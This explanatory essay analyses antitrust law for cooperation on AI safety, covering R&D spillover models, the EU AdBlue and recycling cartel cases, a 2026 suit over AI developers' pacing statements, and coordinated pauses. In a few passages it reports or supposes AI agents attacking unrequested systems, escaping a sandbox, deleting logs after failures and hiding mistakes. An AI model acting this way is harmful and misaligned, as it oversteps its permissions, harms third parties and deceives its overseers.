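A firm that sets its own budget ignores this effect on its rival, while firms that set their budgets together take it into account. If b is above one half, each firm's research helps the other on balance, so they agree to do more. If b is below one half, it hurts the other, so they agree to do less. To find the amount, set the extra profit from one more unit of research equal to its cost:

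- with separate budgets, x = 100(2 − b) / [18 − (2 − b)(1 + b)]
- with a joint budget, x = 100(1 + b) / [18 − (1 + b)²]

At b = 0.1, a joint budget cuts each firm's research from 11.9 units to 6.6, and total sales fall from 75 items to 71. At b = 0.9, it raises each firm's research from 6.9 units to 13.2, and total sales rise from 75 items to 83. But 13.2 units is still well below the 43 units per firm that would be best for society in this example.

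If the firms also coordinated their sales at b = 0.9, each would do still more research, 15.3 units, but total sales would drop to 65. A research venture that spreads into an agreement about products can therefore hurt customers even if it produces more research. When little spills over, coordinating sales lacks even that benefit, because firms do the most research when they compete in both research and sales. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) corrected their ranking to show this in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers: Erratum*.

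Cooperation can also raise b itself, if firms start sharing findings they used to keep secret. The same formulas give these results for firms that start at b = 0.1:

| Arrangement | Spillover b | Research per firm | Fall in each firm's cost per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, little sharing | 0.1 | 11.9 | 13.1 |
| Joint budget, little sharing | 0.1 | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| Separate budgets, full sharing | 1 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
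| Joint budget, full sharing | 1 | 14.3 | 28.6 |

When firms share all their research but set their own budgets, the arrangement resembles the carmakers' free cross-licence as the Justice Department lawyers described it. Each firm does about half as much research because it can use its rival's, but its costs fall almost as far as they would without sharing. A drop in research is therefore not good evidence of harm by itself. In the worst arrangement, firms jointly limit their research budgets and keep their findings secret.

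### What changes for safety research

In this model, only buyers and sellers are affected. But a safeguard against misuse mostly protects other people, so a firm with a better one takes few customers from its rival. This weakens the main reason to agree on less research, so cooperation might help even when b is below one half. But it also weakens the reason to do the research at all. If customers will not pay for a safeguard, two profit-seeking firms may agree to spend nothing on it, unless an accident would hurt them both.

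A safety finding can also lead to regulation, which the model leaves out. The carmakers' cross-licence pushed the spillover close to 1, so the model would predict that a joint budget leads to more research. In the smog game, however, the firms want to hide a device that all of them can use, because it makes a mandate possible.

Finally, the model covers how much research firms do but not when they use the results, so firms with a generous joint budget could still delay using them, as firms allegedly did in the smog case.

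### What happened in real research ventures

The most closely studied American example is Sematech, which 14 chipmakers formed in 1987 to improve semiconductor manufacturing. The US government paid about half of its annual budget of roughly $200 million. In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared members' research spending with that of other firms, using data on 71 firms, six of them members. They found that Sematech led its members to cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year, and concluded that members were sharing results instead of each repeating the same experiments.

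*SEMATECH Revisited*, by Flamm and Wang, found serious problems with that study. Two sets of its published results were mislabeled, some of its 71 firms did not make semiconductors, and Flamm and Wang could not reproduce many of its figures from the same data. They added 46 firms and five more years of data, but the estimates remained very uncertain. They still thought Sematech had probably reduced its members' spending somewhat.

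They also disagreed about what a reduction would mean. Members might have stopped duplicating each other's work, or, if spillovers were modest, they might have agreed to do less, as in the example with b = 0.1. Flamm and Wang were most confident that Sematech was useful to many of its members, who kept paying for it after the government subsidy ended in 1996. Those payments are fair evidence that the members benefited, but members of a successful cartel would also keep paying.

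Evidence from Japan is more encouraging. *Japanese Research Consortia* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 1998) found that companies which often joined government-sponsored consortia spent more on research as a result and got more out of it. *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?* (Branstetter and Sakakibara, 2002) counted members' patents in the relevant technologies before, during and after each project. Consortia did better when more knowledge could spill over between members and when they concentrated on basic research. There was weak evidence that they also did somewhat better when members competed less in selling their products. In a study of 267 Japanese firms over 13 years, Sakakibara found that consortia with members from different industries increased spillovers and research effort.

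These results fit the spillover model fairly well, but they are only a rough guide to AI safety. The Japanese government sponsored the consortia, which may have kept them from becoming agreements to do less research. Patents are also a poor measure of safety research, since a company may never patent a better test for dangerous behaviour. If the findings carry over to AI, a venture that includes universities, security firms and large customers is more promising than one made up only of frontier developers.

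### Which AI safety findings spill over

d’Aspremont and Jacquemin expected general, early-stage research to spill over more than work on a specific product. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that exploratory AI safety research has large spillovers and high upfront costs, so companies probably do too little of it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that an insurer owned jointly by the developers could fund this research.

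Sharing incidents and evaluation methods probably has the largest spillovers of the kinds of cooperation that Felstead lists. If one developer discovers that its agents delete log files when a task goes wrong, its rivals can check their own agents the same day. A good test for whether a model can help design a pathogen is useful to every developer, and few customers would choose a model because its maker had invented the test. Joint funding is likely to increase research in these areas.

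Protection against hidden instructions in emails is different, because businesses will pay for it. Rivals can copy the general idea from a published paper, but much of the quality may depend on private data, training methods and engineering. A developer that falls behind could lose customers. If developers set a joint budget for this work without sharing their data, methods and engineering, they would have good reason to spend less than they do now.

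Many safeguards benefit from both cooperation and competition. If developers share the attacks that got past an old filter for dangerous biology questions, all of them can block those attacks. But a filter that is cheap to run and does not refuse ordinary students' questions is also a selling point, and developers have more reason to keep improving it if they expect a rival to release a better one.

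## The European car emissions and recycling cases

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on how well their diesel cars cleaned their exhaust. The Commission had never before treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel. All three German companies accepted liability, so the facts are better established than in the smog case, where the American carmakers admitted nothing.

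### The AdBlue meetings

Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen (with its Audi and Porsche brands) held regular technical meetings known as "circles of five". One subject was selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the driver then has to refill the car's AdBlue tank sooner.

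On 25 June 2009 the companies agreed to use small tanks in Europe that would last for 10,000 km, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish text of its official summary. For most manufacturers that meant 8 to 10 litres, assuming a car used 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 km. Together, the tank size and the range limited how much fluid a car could use per kilometre. A car that used 2 litres per 1,000 km to clean its exhaust more thoroughly would empty a 10-litre tank after 5,000 km.

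The companies knew that more AdBlue could make some models cleaner than the law required in some real driving conditions. They signalled to one another that they would not try to do better than the legal standard, and they exchanged figures on their models' AdBlue tank sizes, ranges and assumed consumption. In 2011 they confirmed that they wanted to move to smaller tanks. They kept coordinating until 1 October 2014, when they acknowledged at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform size.

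Small tanks were lighter, saved fuel and took up less room. Each company could have weighed those advantages for itself.

### Why the agreement was illegal

The Commission classed the agreement as a restriction by object because it limited technical development. Before the talks, each company had to worry that a rival would sell a cleaner car. Once it knew the others would only meet the legal standard, it had less reason to go further.

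Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to do no more than emission law requires, so the offence did not depend on whether the cars broke the emission limits. The Commission did not determine whether they did, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated the use of defeat devices to cheat emission tests.

The companies also never carried out the plan in full. McHugh and Cassert (2021), in *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion*, reported Volkswagen's claim that the tanks all three companies fitted were two to three times bigger than those discussed in the talks, so customers had suffered no harm. This was no defence, because an agreement can be a restriction by object even if the companies never implement it, as Hornkohl and Jorna (2021) explain in *Uncharted legal territory*. The bigger tanks also don't show that customers were unharmed, since a tank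 can be bigger than the agreed size and still smaller than it would have been if the companies had competed. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues estimated that the collusion did increase pollution.

The Commission had also accused the companies of holding back particle filters for petrol cars, but it dropped that charge for lack of evidence. Because the companies settled, the Commission did not have to defend its new theory against three well-funded opponents, and the decision carries less weight than a court judgment would.

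### The fines

Volkswagen paid €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler would have paid about €727 million, but it had reported the cartel in December 2015 and received full immunity. Anyone who joins such an agreement has to trust that no other member will report it first.

To set the fines, the Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of diesel cars with the AdBlue system, multiplied that by the 5.27 years the conduct lasted, and added another 16% of those sales as a deterrent, for a total of roughly one year's sales. It then took off 20% because the theory was new and a further 10% for settling. Volkswagen also got 45% off for its evidence. BMW therefore paid about 72% of a year's sales of these cars, although the companies had largely failed to carry out their plan.

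### What the carmakers could still do together

On the day of the decision, the European Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter (*Case AT.40178*, 2021) listing eight kinds of cooperation that the department saw no reason to investigate further.

| What the carmakers did together | Main reason for leaving it alone |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for dosing AdBlue | Each company configured it for its own models |
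| Focused joint work on liquid systems | Each could still develop and sell other technologies |
| Standardized the filler neck | Drivers could use any bottle or pump |
| Wrote specifications for parts | These were minimum requirements, and each company could ask for more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers could make one product for every car |
| Discussed refill warnings | Buyers were unlikely to choose a car for its warnings |
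| Planned a refill network | Drivers needed one, and the companies could share demand data as anonymous totals |
| Prepared a common position on future laws | It was limited to influencing legislation |

Several of these cases have close parallels in AI safety. Developers could build testing software together if each decided for itself how to use the results. They could agree on a common format for incident reports, or on minimum security requirements for the data centres they rent. In most of the eight cases, the department reasoned that the shared work did not limit how well any company could clean its exhaust, or left each company free to do something better. The letter gives only the department's view and is not a formal Commission decision.

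### Keeping quiet about recycling

On 1 April 2025 the Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) punished carmakers for agreeing to limit what they told customers about recycling. The law required cars to be at least 85% recyclable and manufacturers to publish information about this. According to the CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025), from May 2002 to September 2017 manufacturers agreed not to advertise that their cars exceeded the legal minimum. From June 2007 they also agreed not to advertise how much recycled material their new cars contained, although Renault asked to be exempt from this.

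The manufacturers put the agreement in a document called the "ELV Charta" (ELV stands for end-of-life vehicle). They wanted to "avoid a competitive race" in advertising, according to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*. Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million over end-of-life vehicles recycling*, a reprint of the Commission's announcement, reports that they also wanted to keep buyers from considering recycling when choosing a car, which could ease the pressure on companies to exceed the legal requirements. Although the manufacturers did not agree to make their cars less recyclable, a company has less reason to pay for an improvement it cannot advertise.

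The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) organized and chaired meetings, and intervened when a manufacturer broke the terms. A British trade body, the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, settled a few disputes. An industry body for AI safety could end up playing the same role if, for example, its staff told a member that a planned announcement went further than the other members had agreed.

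The Commission fined 15 carmakers and ACEA about €458 million in total. The CMA fined ten carmakers and the two trade bodies £77.7 million. Mercedes-Benz had reported the cartel to both authorities and paid nothing. ACEA's share of the Commission's fines was only €500,000, partly because the Commission was already fining its members, according to *EU*, a commentary by the law firm Bird & Bird.

These totals also cover a second agreement, in which carmakers refused to pay dismantlers for handling scrap cars. The CMA imposed separate fines for the two agreements, which add up to about £62 million for the agreement to stay silent in advertising and £16 million for the other. It treated both agreements as restrictions by object and made no finding about their effect on customers.

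### The fear of comparing notes

In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW's spokesman, Rebstock, described the company's wrongdoing as "excessive transparency". In BMW's account, the carmakers were trying to get the oil industry to build AdBlue pumps, and they openly told the oil companies and their own trade associations so. BMW then gave its cars much larger AdBlue tanks than the group had discussed, and fitted most of the cars with two.

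Bird & Bird point out that in both the emissions and the recycling cases, the companies had cooperated lawfully for years and only a few of the topics they discussed were illegal. The companies in the recycling case trained their staff in competition law, yet apparently nobody noticed when the talks moved to commercial strategy. An engineer who cannot tell which topics are legally risky may stop talking to rivals altogether, even about work that would make everyone's products safer.

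Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, replied that companies may cooperate when it brings benefits such as introducing a new technology faster, but may not coordinate to "limit the full potential of any type of technology". She also said the Commission would publish its letter to the carmakers to guide other industries (Hirst, 2021, *EU guidance to German carmakers on tech cooperation to be made public*).

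Her answer works for agreements. The German companies went beyond exchanging information when they set a target and told each other they would not do better than the legal standard. The recycling group put its agreement in writing and challenged members who broke it. Engineers can avoid doing either of those things.

It is harder to know which numbers they may share, because the Commission counted the exchange of tank sizes and ranges as part of the offence. One solution in the letter is to share only anonymous totals. Each carmaker could have told a neutral third party how much AdBlue its cars would need, and the third party could have passed the sum to the oil companies. Totals hide less in an industry with very few companies. If three AI developers shared only their total spending on safety, each could subtract its own and learn what the other two spent combined.

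### The 2023 conditions for sustainability standards

In 2023 the Commission revised its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors and added a chapter on sustainability. The chapter includes a safe harbour, a set of published conditions under which the Commission considers a shared standard unlikely to harm competition. The standard must meet all of these conditions:

- The process is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
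- Companies that do not want to take part are under no obligation to comply.
- Participants can accept binding requirements, but remain free to adopt higher standards.
- Participants exchange only the commercially sensitive information that the standard needs.
- Companies that did not take part can adopt the standard later on non-discriminatory terms.
- The standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or else the participants together hold no more than 20% of any affected market.

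The condition on higher standards is the most important one here. If the German carmakers had agreed to fit tanks of at least 20 litres, any of them could have fitted a larger one. A standard that fails one of the conditions is not automatically illegal, but the Commission would have to assess it individually, and the companies could still argue that its benefits justify it under Article 101(3).

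It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. The guidelines define the term broadly, with an open-ended list of examples that includes reducing pollution, upholding human rights and fostering resilient infrastructure. A standard to stop models from helping people attack power grids would fit fairly well, while one to make chatbots give fewer wrong answers looks more like ordinary product quality. But this may not matter much, because the guidelines' general chapter on technical standards also favours open participation, voluntary adoption and fair access.

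Market share is probably a bigger obstacle. The leading frontier developers together almost certainly hold more than 20% of the market, so they would have to show that their standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality. This should be easy to show for a shared test. If a developer with ten million subscribers spends $2 million a year on the test, its annual costs rise by 20 cents per subscriber.

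A coordinated pause would be harder to defend, because it would stop companies from releasing models before the agreed waiting time ends and leave customers with older models in the meantime. It would still appear to meet the condition on higher standards, since any developer could wait longer than agreed. An assessment therefore has to consider what a standard prevents participants from doing as well as whether they can exceed it.

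### Two AI examples

Suppose a law requires developers to publish the results of three safety tests for each new model, and five developers agree to publish no others. One of them has a fourth test, which measures how often its agents hide their mistakes. It can still run the test, but a hospital choosing between models will never see the result. This closely resembles the recycling case, and the developers would probably lose a competition case even if all their models had excellent results. They would have a better argument for jointly withholding technical details that could help someone build a weapon, but that argument would not justify withholding the scores.

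Suppose the developers agree to use no more than 2% of their computing power to monitor what their agents do. If 2% is enough to check one action in five, a developer that wanted to check every action would need 10%, which the agreement would forbid. The cap would limit monitoring as the small AdBlue tank limited exhaust cleaning. The developers could say that the cap leaves more computing power for customers, much as a small tank left more room in the car. That might be a good reason for a developer to choose 2% on its own, but not to promise its rivals that it will never use more. Under the reasoning in the emissions case, the agreement would be illegal even if every developer broke it and used 5%.

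If they agreed to reserve at least 2%, a developer could still check every action and advertise that it did.

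## When signals and conditional promises become an agreement

The European carmakers held meetings and put some of their terms in writing, so investigators could show that they had agreed. AI developers have mostly discussed slowing down in essays, social media posts and published safety policies. Anyone who sues them under section 1 of the Sherman Act has to show that these statements amount to an agreement.

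### What counts as an agreement

Two companies have an agreement if they have committed themselves to a common plan, even with a nod. The agreement does not have to be written down or legally enforceable. Making the same decision is not enough by itself. If a petrol station raises its prices and the one across the road copies it an hour later, that is parallel conduct, which is lawful if each owner decided alone. An invitation to collude is a proposal for a common plan that no rival has accepted.

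Section 1 does not cover an invitation to collude that no one accepts, but the FTC can challenge one under its own statute. In 2004 the head of Valassis, which printed newspaper coupon inserts, told stock analysts on a call how the company would end a price war with its only rival. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude even though he had said it in public, and Valassis settled in 2006. Private parties cannot sue under that statute, so customers who sue must show that a rival accepted.

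Courts can infer acceptance from what companies do. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, and each copy of the letter named all eight. He demanded that they require cheaper cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for films that had already played at his own, and not to show those films in double bills. There was no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the letter with each other, but they imposed the terms almost unanimously in several large cities. This was a sharp break with past practice, and any distributor that did it alone risked losing business. The Supreme Court held it was enough that each distributor knew the plan called for joint action and took part in it.

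*Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984) set the test for the evidence a plaintiff needs at trial. Monsanto had stopped supplying Spray-Rite, a discount seller of weedkiller, after other distributors complained about its prices. The Court said complaints followed by a termination were not enough, since Monsanto might have had its own reasons. The evidence must tend to exclude independent action and point to a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Spray-Rite still won, because Monsanto had pressed other discounters to charge its suggested prices and at least one had given in.

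*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) applies earlier, when a judge decides whether a complaint can go forward. The complaint must contain facts that, if true, plausibly suggest an agreement. Telephone subscribers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. They quoted one chief executive's public remark that entering a neighbour's territory might make quick money but would not be right. The Court dismissed the case because each company had obvious reasons of its own to stay out of the others' territories. Plaintiffs whose complaints are dismissed at this stage usually never see the defendants' emails, where the best evidence would be.

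European law can be stricter with companies that stay silent. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that national courts could presume that an agency which knew of the message had joined a concerted practice, unless it distanced itself from the practice or rebutted the presumption another way. An AI developer that privately received a rival's proposed release date would therefore be wise to reject it openly.

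### From the July statement to the September talks

In July 2026 employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 people. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the resulting acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

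On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly speeding up its own development, and a group of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

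- Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so they can check its safety practices.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. He acknowledged that some forms of the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. He wrote that the government would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" but would not have to take part in the companies' talks. He also said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

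Rivals responded the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive would match the commitment to outside evaluators. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI posted "Dario is right" (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with the proposals.

Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but that OpenAI could start "providing this confidence" without waiting for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

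### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly than they would have under competition. They say this reduces the value of their subscriptions. They are asking for treble damages, an order to stop the conduct and a jury trial.

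According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to private companies deciding the pace of AI development together. They do not object to a company that slows down on its own, or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that they also do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Whether safety could excuse an agreement is a separate question that arises only if the plaintiffs prove there was one.

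The plaintiffs argue that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" their agreement. In their account, Amodei's essay was the offer, Altman's response was the acceptance and Lehane's remarks were the confirmation. They also cite the July statement as a sign that the coordination started earlier. The complaint cites no internal documents, minutes or confidential witnesses.

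The four companies did not immediately answer Huamani's request for comment, and no news outlet appears to have reported a ruling by early December 2026. Anthropic's likely defence appears in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), which describes the company's safety steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and proposes legislation to govern the pace.

### Did anyone promise to slow down?

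The companies' clearest promises are about evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI can each let outsiders inspect their work without promising to delay any release. The plaintiffs could reply that Amodei called evaluators the key step for verifying any commitments on pace, and that cartels also need a way to check that members are keeping their word. That makes evaluators useful for enforcing a slowdown, but it does not show that the companies have agreed to one.

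Amodei's second step is closer to what the plaintiffs need, since it calls for joint limits on progress, but he set no specific limit or date. The Texas distributors received exact terms, so a court could check whether they had followed them. A developer that wanted to accept Amodei's proposal would still have to ask how much to slow down and for how long.

Musk endorsed an opinion without promising to do anything. Altman's remark about not waiting for an exemption is ambiguous. The plaintiffs treat it as proof that OpenAI knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. But "providing this confidence" could just mean bringing in evaluators or publishing test results, which a company can do without an exemption.

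Lehane's disclosure is the most useful evidence for the plaintiffs because it shows that competitors were talking privately before they spoke in public. The talks were probably lawful if they were about how to report incidents, but the plaintiffs' case would become much stronger if the companies discussed when to start training their next models. Lehane named only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the claim against SpaceXAI looks the weakest.

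### Did anyone slow down?

Gibson reported on 14 September that OpenAI had postponed its Astra model the previous week to strengthen safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold. The delay came before Amodei's essay, so OpenAI cannot have been accepting the essay's proposal. The timing does not fully clear the company, because the private talks had probably started by then, but OpenAI had given its own reason for the delay.

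OpenAI also had its own reason for a later pause. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for the second time, after its agents had again escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. Almost any developer might pause after that. The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit (covered in Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026) would have a better case if Google and Anthropic had paused for the same number of weeks without an incident of their own.

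In November Amodei wrote that "everything is happening faster". This suggests that any slowdown was small, although progress might have been faster still without one.

To prove an illegal agreement, the plaintiffs do not strictly need to show that anyone slowed down, because companies can break section 1 by making an agreement they never carry out. But to win damages, they must show that the agreement cost them something. A subscriber paying $20 a month spent about $4 in the six days between the essay and the lawsuit. If slower progress made the service 5% less valuable, the loss was 20 cents, or 60 cents when trebled. Calculating even that much would require knowing how good the models would otherwise have been. An order against future coordination is a more realistic goal, because the plaintiffs would need to show only a threat of harm.

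### Could lobbying explain the statements?

Someone who wanted the government to regulate the pace of AI would have good reason to write what Amodei wrote. The July signatories addressed their request to the government, and he wrote in his essay that joint limits would need government support. The protection for joint lobbying generally covers such requests. The July statement also had prominent signatories from Meta, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, which the plaintiffs did not sue.

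The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating. This inference is weak because a careful company would ask before doing anything. Treating such requests as evidence of guilt would also discourage companies from making them.

The July statement's claims about competition are more dangerous to the defendants. In *Interstate Circuit*, it mattered that a distributor acting alone would have lost business, because that made it unlikely that all of them had acted independently. More than a thousand employees have signed the July statement, which says that AI developers face the same kind of pressure. If all four companies later slowed down together, the plaintiffs could quote it to argue that none would have done so without assurances from the others. Stronger arguments that a pause requires coordination would also make a simultaneous pause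 harder to explain as a coincidence.

A shared danger, rather than an agreement, could explain why several companies slow down at once. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own, and several might independently decide to test for longer after reading about the attack. Fudenberg and Koh's model also predicts that rivals will slow down separately when the risk of disaster is high enough.

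On the public evidence, the plaintiffs have shown an invitation and some private contact, but not a commitment to limit progress. A judge could reasonably rule either way under *Twombly*, because the private talks go beyond parallel conduct. The plaintiffs would probably fail the *Monsanto* test without documents showing what the companies discussed.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

A developer can also tie its safety commitments to what other companies do. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a monthly summary by the law firm Cravath, reports that Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying some potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

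The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

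Other promises work in the opposite direction. The legal website Lawfare quotes a leading developer as saying it expects that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

A company that writes such a policy on its own can change what its rivals do, even though it has not agreed to anything. In the AI race described earlier, a developer gains 20 by rushing alone and loses 20 if its rival rushes too. If the rival's published policy makes clear that it will respond immediately by lowering its own safeguards, the developer can no longer expect to rush alone. It would get 0 for holding back and −20 for rushing, so it holds back, and both companies keep their safeguards.

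The smog game has the same payoffs, so the same kind of policy could keep a safety device off the market. If each carmaker announced that it would introduce the device as soon as the other did, neither could profit from going first, and both might withhold it. Conditional policies therefore tend to preserve whatever the companies are already doing, good or bad.

They can also weaken safeguards when one company ignores the others. Suppose two developers block 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks and a third releases an equally capable model that blocks 70%. If both careful developers had a clause like OpenAI's, each could cut its rate to 71% and still be more protective than the third. The requirement not to increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it is easier to meet when attackers can use the third company's model instead. The least careful developer could set the standard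 for all three without speaking to the other two.

A policy like Anthropic's has its own weakness, because the commitment is weakest when competition is closest. If two developers are a month apart, neither may think it has a significant lead. Both could then continue with research they consider dangerous without breaking a commitment. Anthropic's change is still understandable, because a company that stops alone may lose its position without making anyone safer.

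Conditional promises to pause have no effect if every developer is waiting for another to stop, so one has to go first for its own reasons. Suppose one developer pauses because its model failed a test, and two others then pause because they had publicly promised to follow. All three have stopped, possibly without an agreement. But if the first developer paused because it was counting on those promises, a plaintiff could argue that the promises were an offer and the pause was an acceptance.

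The companies would also have to verify each other's pauses. OpenAI can test a rival's released model without the rival's help, but it cannot see whether the rival has stopped training the next one. If developers proved they had paused by sending each other their training schedules, they would be exchanging the kind of information that helped condemn the German carmakers. An outside evaluator could instead confirm publicly that a company had paused, without giving its rivals the schedule.

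## Whether safety can justify holding back a product

If a court found that developers had agreed to pause, they would probably argue that they did it to protect the public. American courts have mostly rejected that kind of defence, even from engineers whose mistakes can kill people. The courts have been more willing to allow short delays that serve a joint project.

### How a coordinated pause would work

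Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published one of the most detailed proposals in 2023. As Felstead describes it, their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure. They also stop developing and deploying similar models, and publish no related research.
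4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Developers resume work only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

The third step creates most of the antitrust risk, because it can stop a company whose own models have not failed any test. There is a good reason for it, since similar models may well have the same capability. But the ban on publishing is too broad. It makes sense for details that would help an attacker, but applying it to a new safeguard would be an innovation restraint, because nobody else could build on the work.

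Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In Felstead's analysis, the legal risk depends mostly on what the developers promise.

| Version | What the developers promise | Risk under section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though the public may press them to stop | Low, because they have no agreement |
| Shared auditor | Each signs its own contract with the same auditor, and must pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed | Significant, but with an argument for the rule of reason |
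| Pausing agreement | They sign a contract with each other to have their models tested, report failures and pause | High, possibly per se |
| Legal duty | Nothing, because a law tells them when to pause | None for obeying the law |

Public pressure alone may achieve little. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused.

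Developers who use a shared auditor could still face antitrust liability, even if they have no contract with each other. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* had no such contract and lost. Developers would be in a similar position if they knew that their rivals had signed the same terms with the same auditor. Felstead thinks they could argue for the rule of reason if the auditor was independent and its tests left no room for discretion. Such tests would also make it harder for a developer to call a pause just because a rival was about to overtake it.

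### Why an effective pause is easy to prove

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the measures needed for a pause to hold are also evidence of an agreement. Developers need to commit to the pause, notify each other of failures, check that everyone has stopped and penalize anyone who has not. The plaintiffs in the September lawsuit have to argue from public statements. If the developers had set up an effective pause, the plaintiffs could show the judge the contract, the failure notices and the inspection reports.

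A vaguer pause would be easier to defend, but developers could not rely on it.

Anthropic's own proposal shows the problem. In June 2026 the company's Anthropic Institute published an essay, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, about the possibility that AI systems will design and build their own successors. The essay reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase as of May. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause frontier development, and that it expected to take part if others verifiably did. It set these conditions for a meaningful pause:

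- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier take part, in more than one country.
- They agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each can verify that the others have stopped.
- The terms specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes.

The conditions are sensible. Anthropic noted that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly continued training during a pause could take the lead. A company that paused alone would mainly put another in front. But a pause that met all four conditions would almost certainly count as an agreement under section 1. Including developers from several countries would also expose it to other competition laws, such as Article 101.

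### The argument against a safety defence

The main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society's code of ethics forbade its 69,000 members to bid against each other on price. A client had to choose an engineer on background and reputation before discussing the fee. If the client insisted on comparing prices, the engineer had to withdraw.

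The government sued in 1972. The Society admitted that it had the rule, but argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, inferior work that endangered the public. The trial court refused to examine whether this was true. The Supreme Court held that it did not need to, for these reasons:

1. The rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition, not whether competition is good for the public.
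2. Congress had already decided that competition is good when it passed the Sherman Act. The Act assumes that buyers who can choose between rival offers will get better quality and safety as well as lower prices.
3. The ban could only prevent cheap, inferior work by keeping fees up. The Society's defence therefore confirmed that the ban suppressed competition.
4. Dangerous products are no exception. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can all cause serious harm, so an exception for them would practically repeal the Act.
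5. If an industry believes that competition does not suit it, it should ask Congress for an exemption. Congress has granted them to agricultural cooperatives and insurers, among others.

The Court therefore held that the ban violated section 1 on its face. The third reason is a particular problem for a coordinated pause. The developers would say that the pause protects the public by stopping them from racing to release, but it could protect the public only by delaying releases.

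The Court did not object to individual caution. An engineer could refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and a client could choose to pay more for safety.

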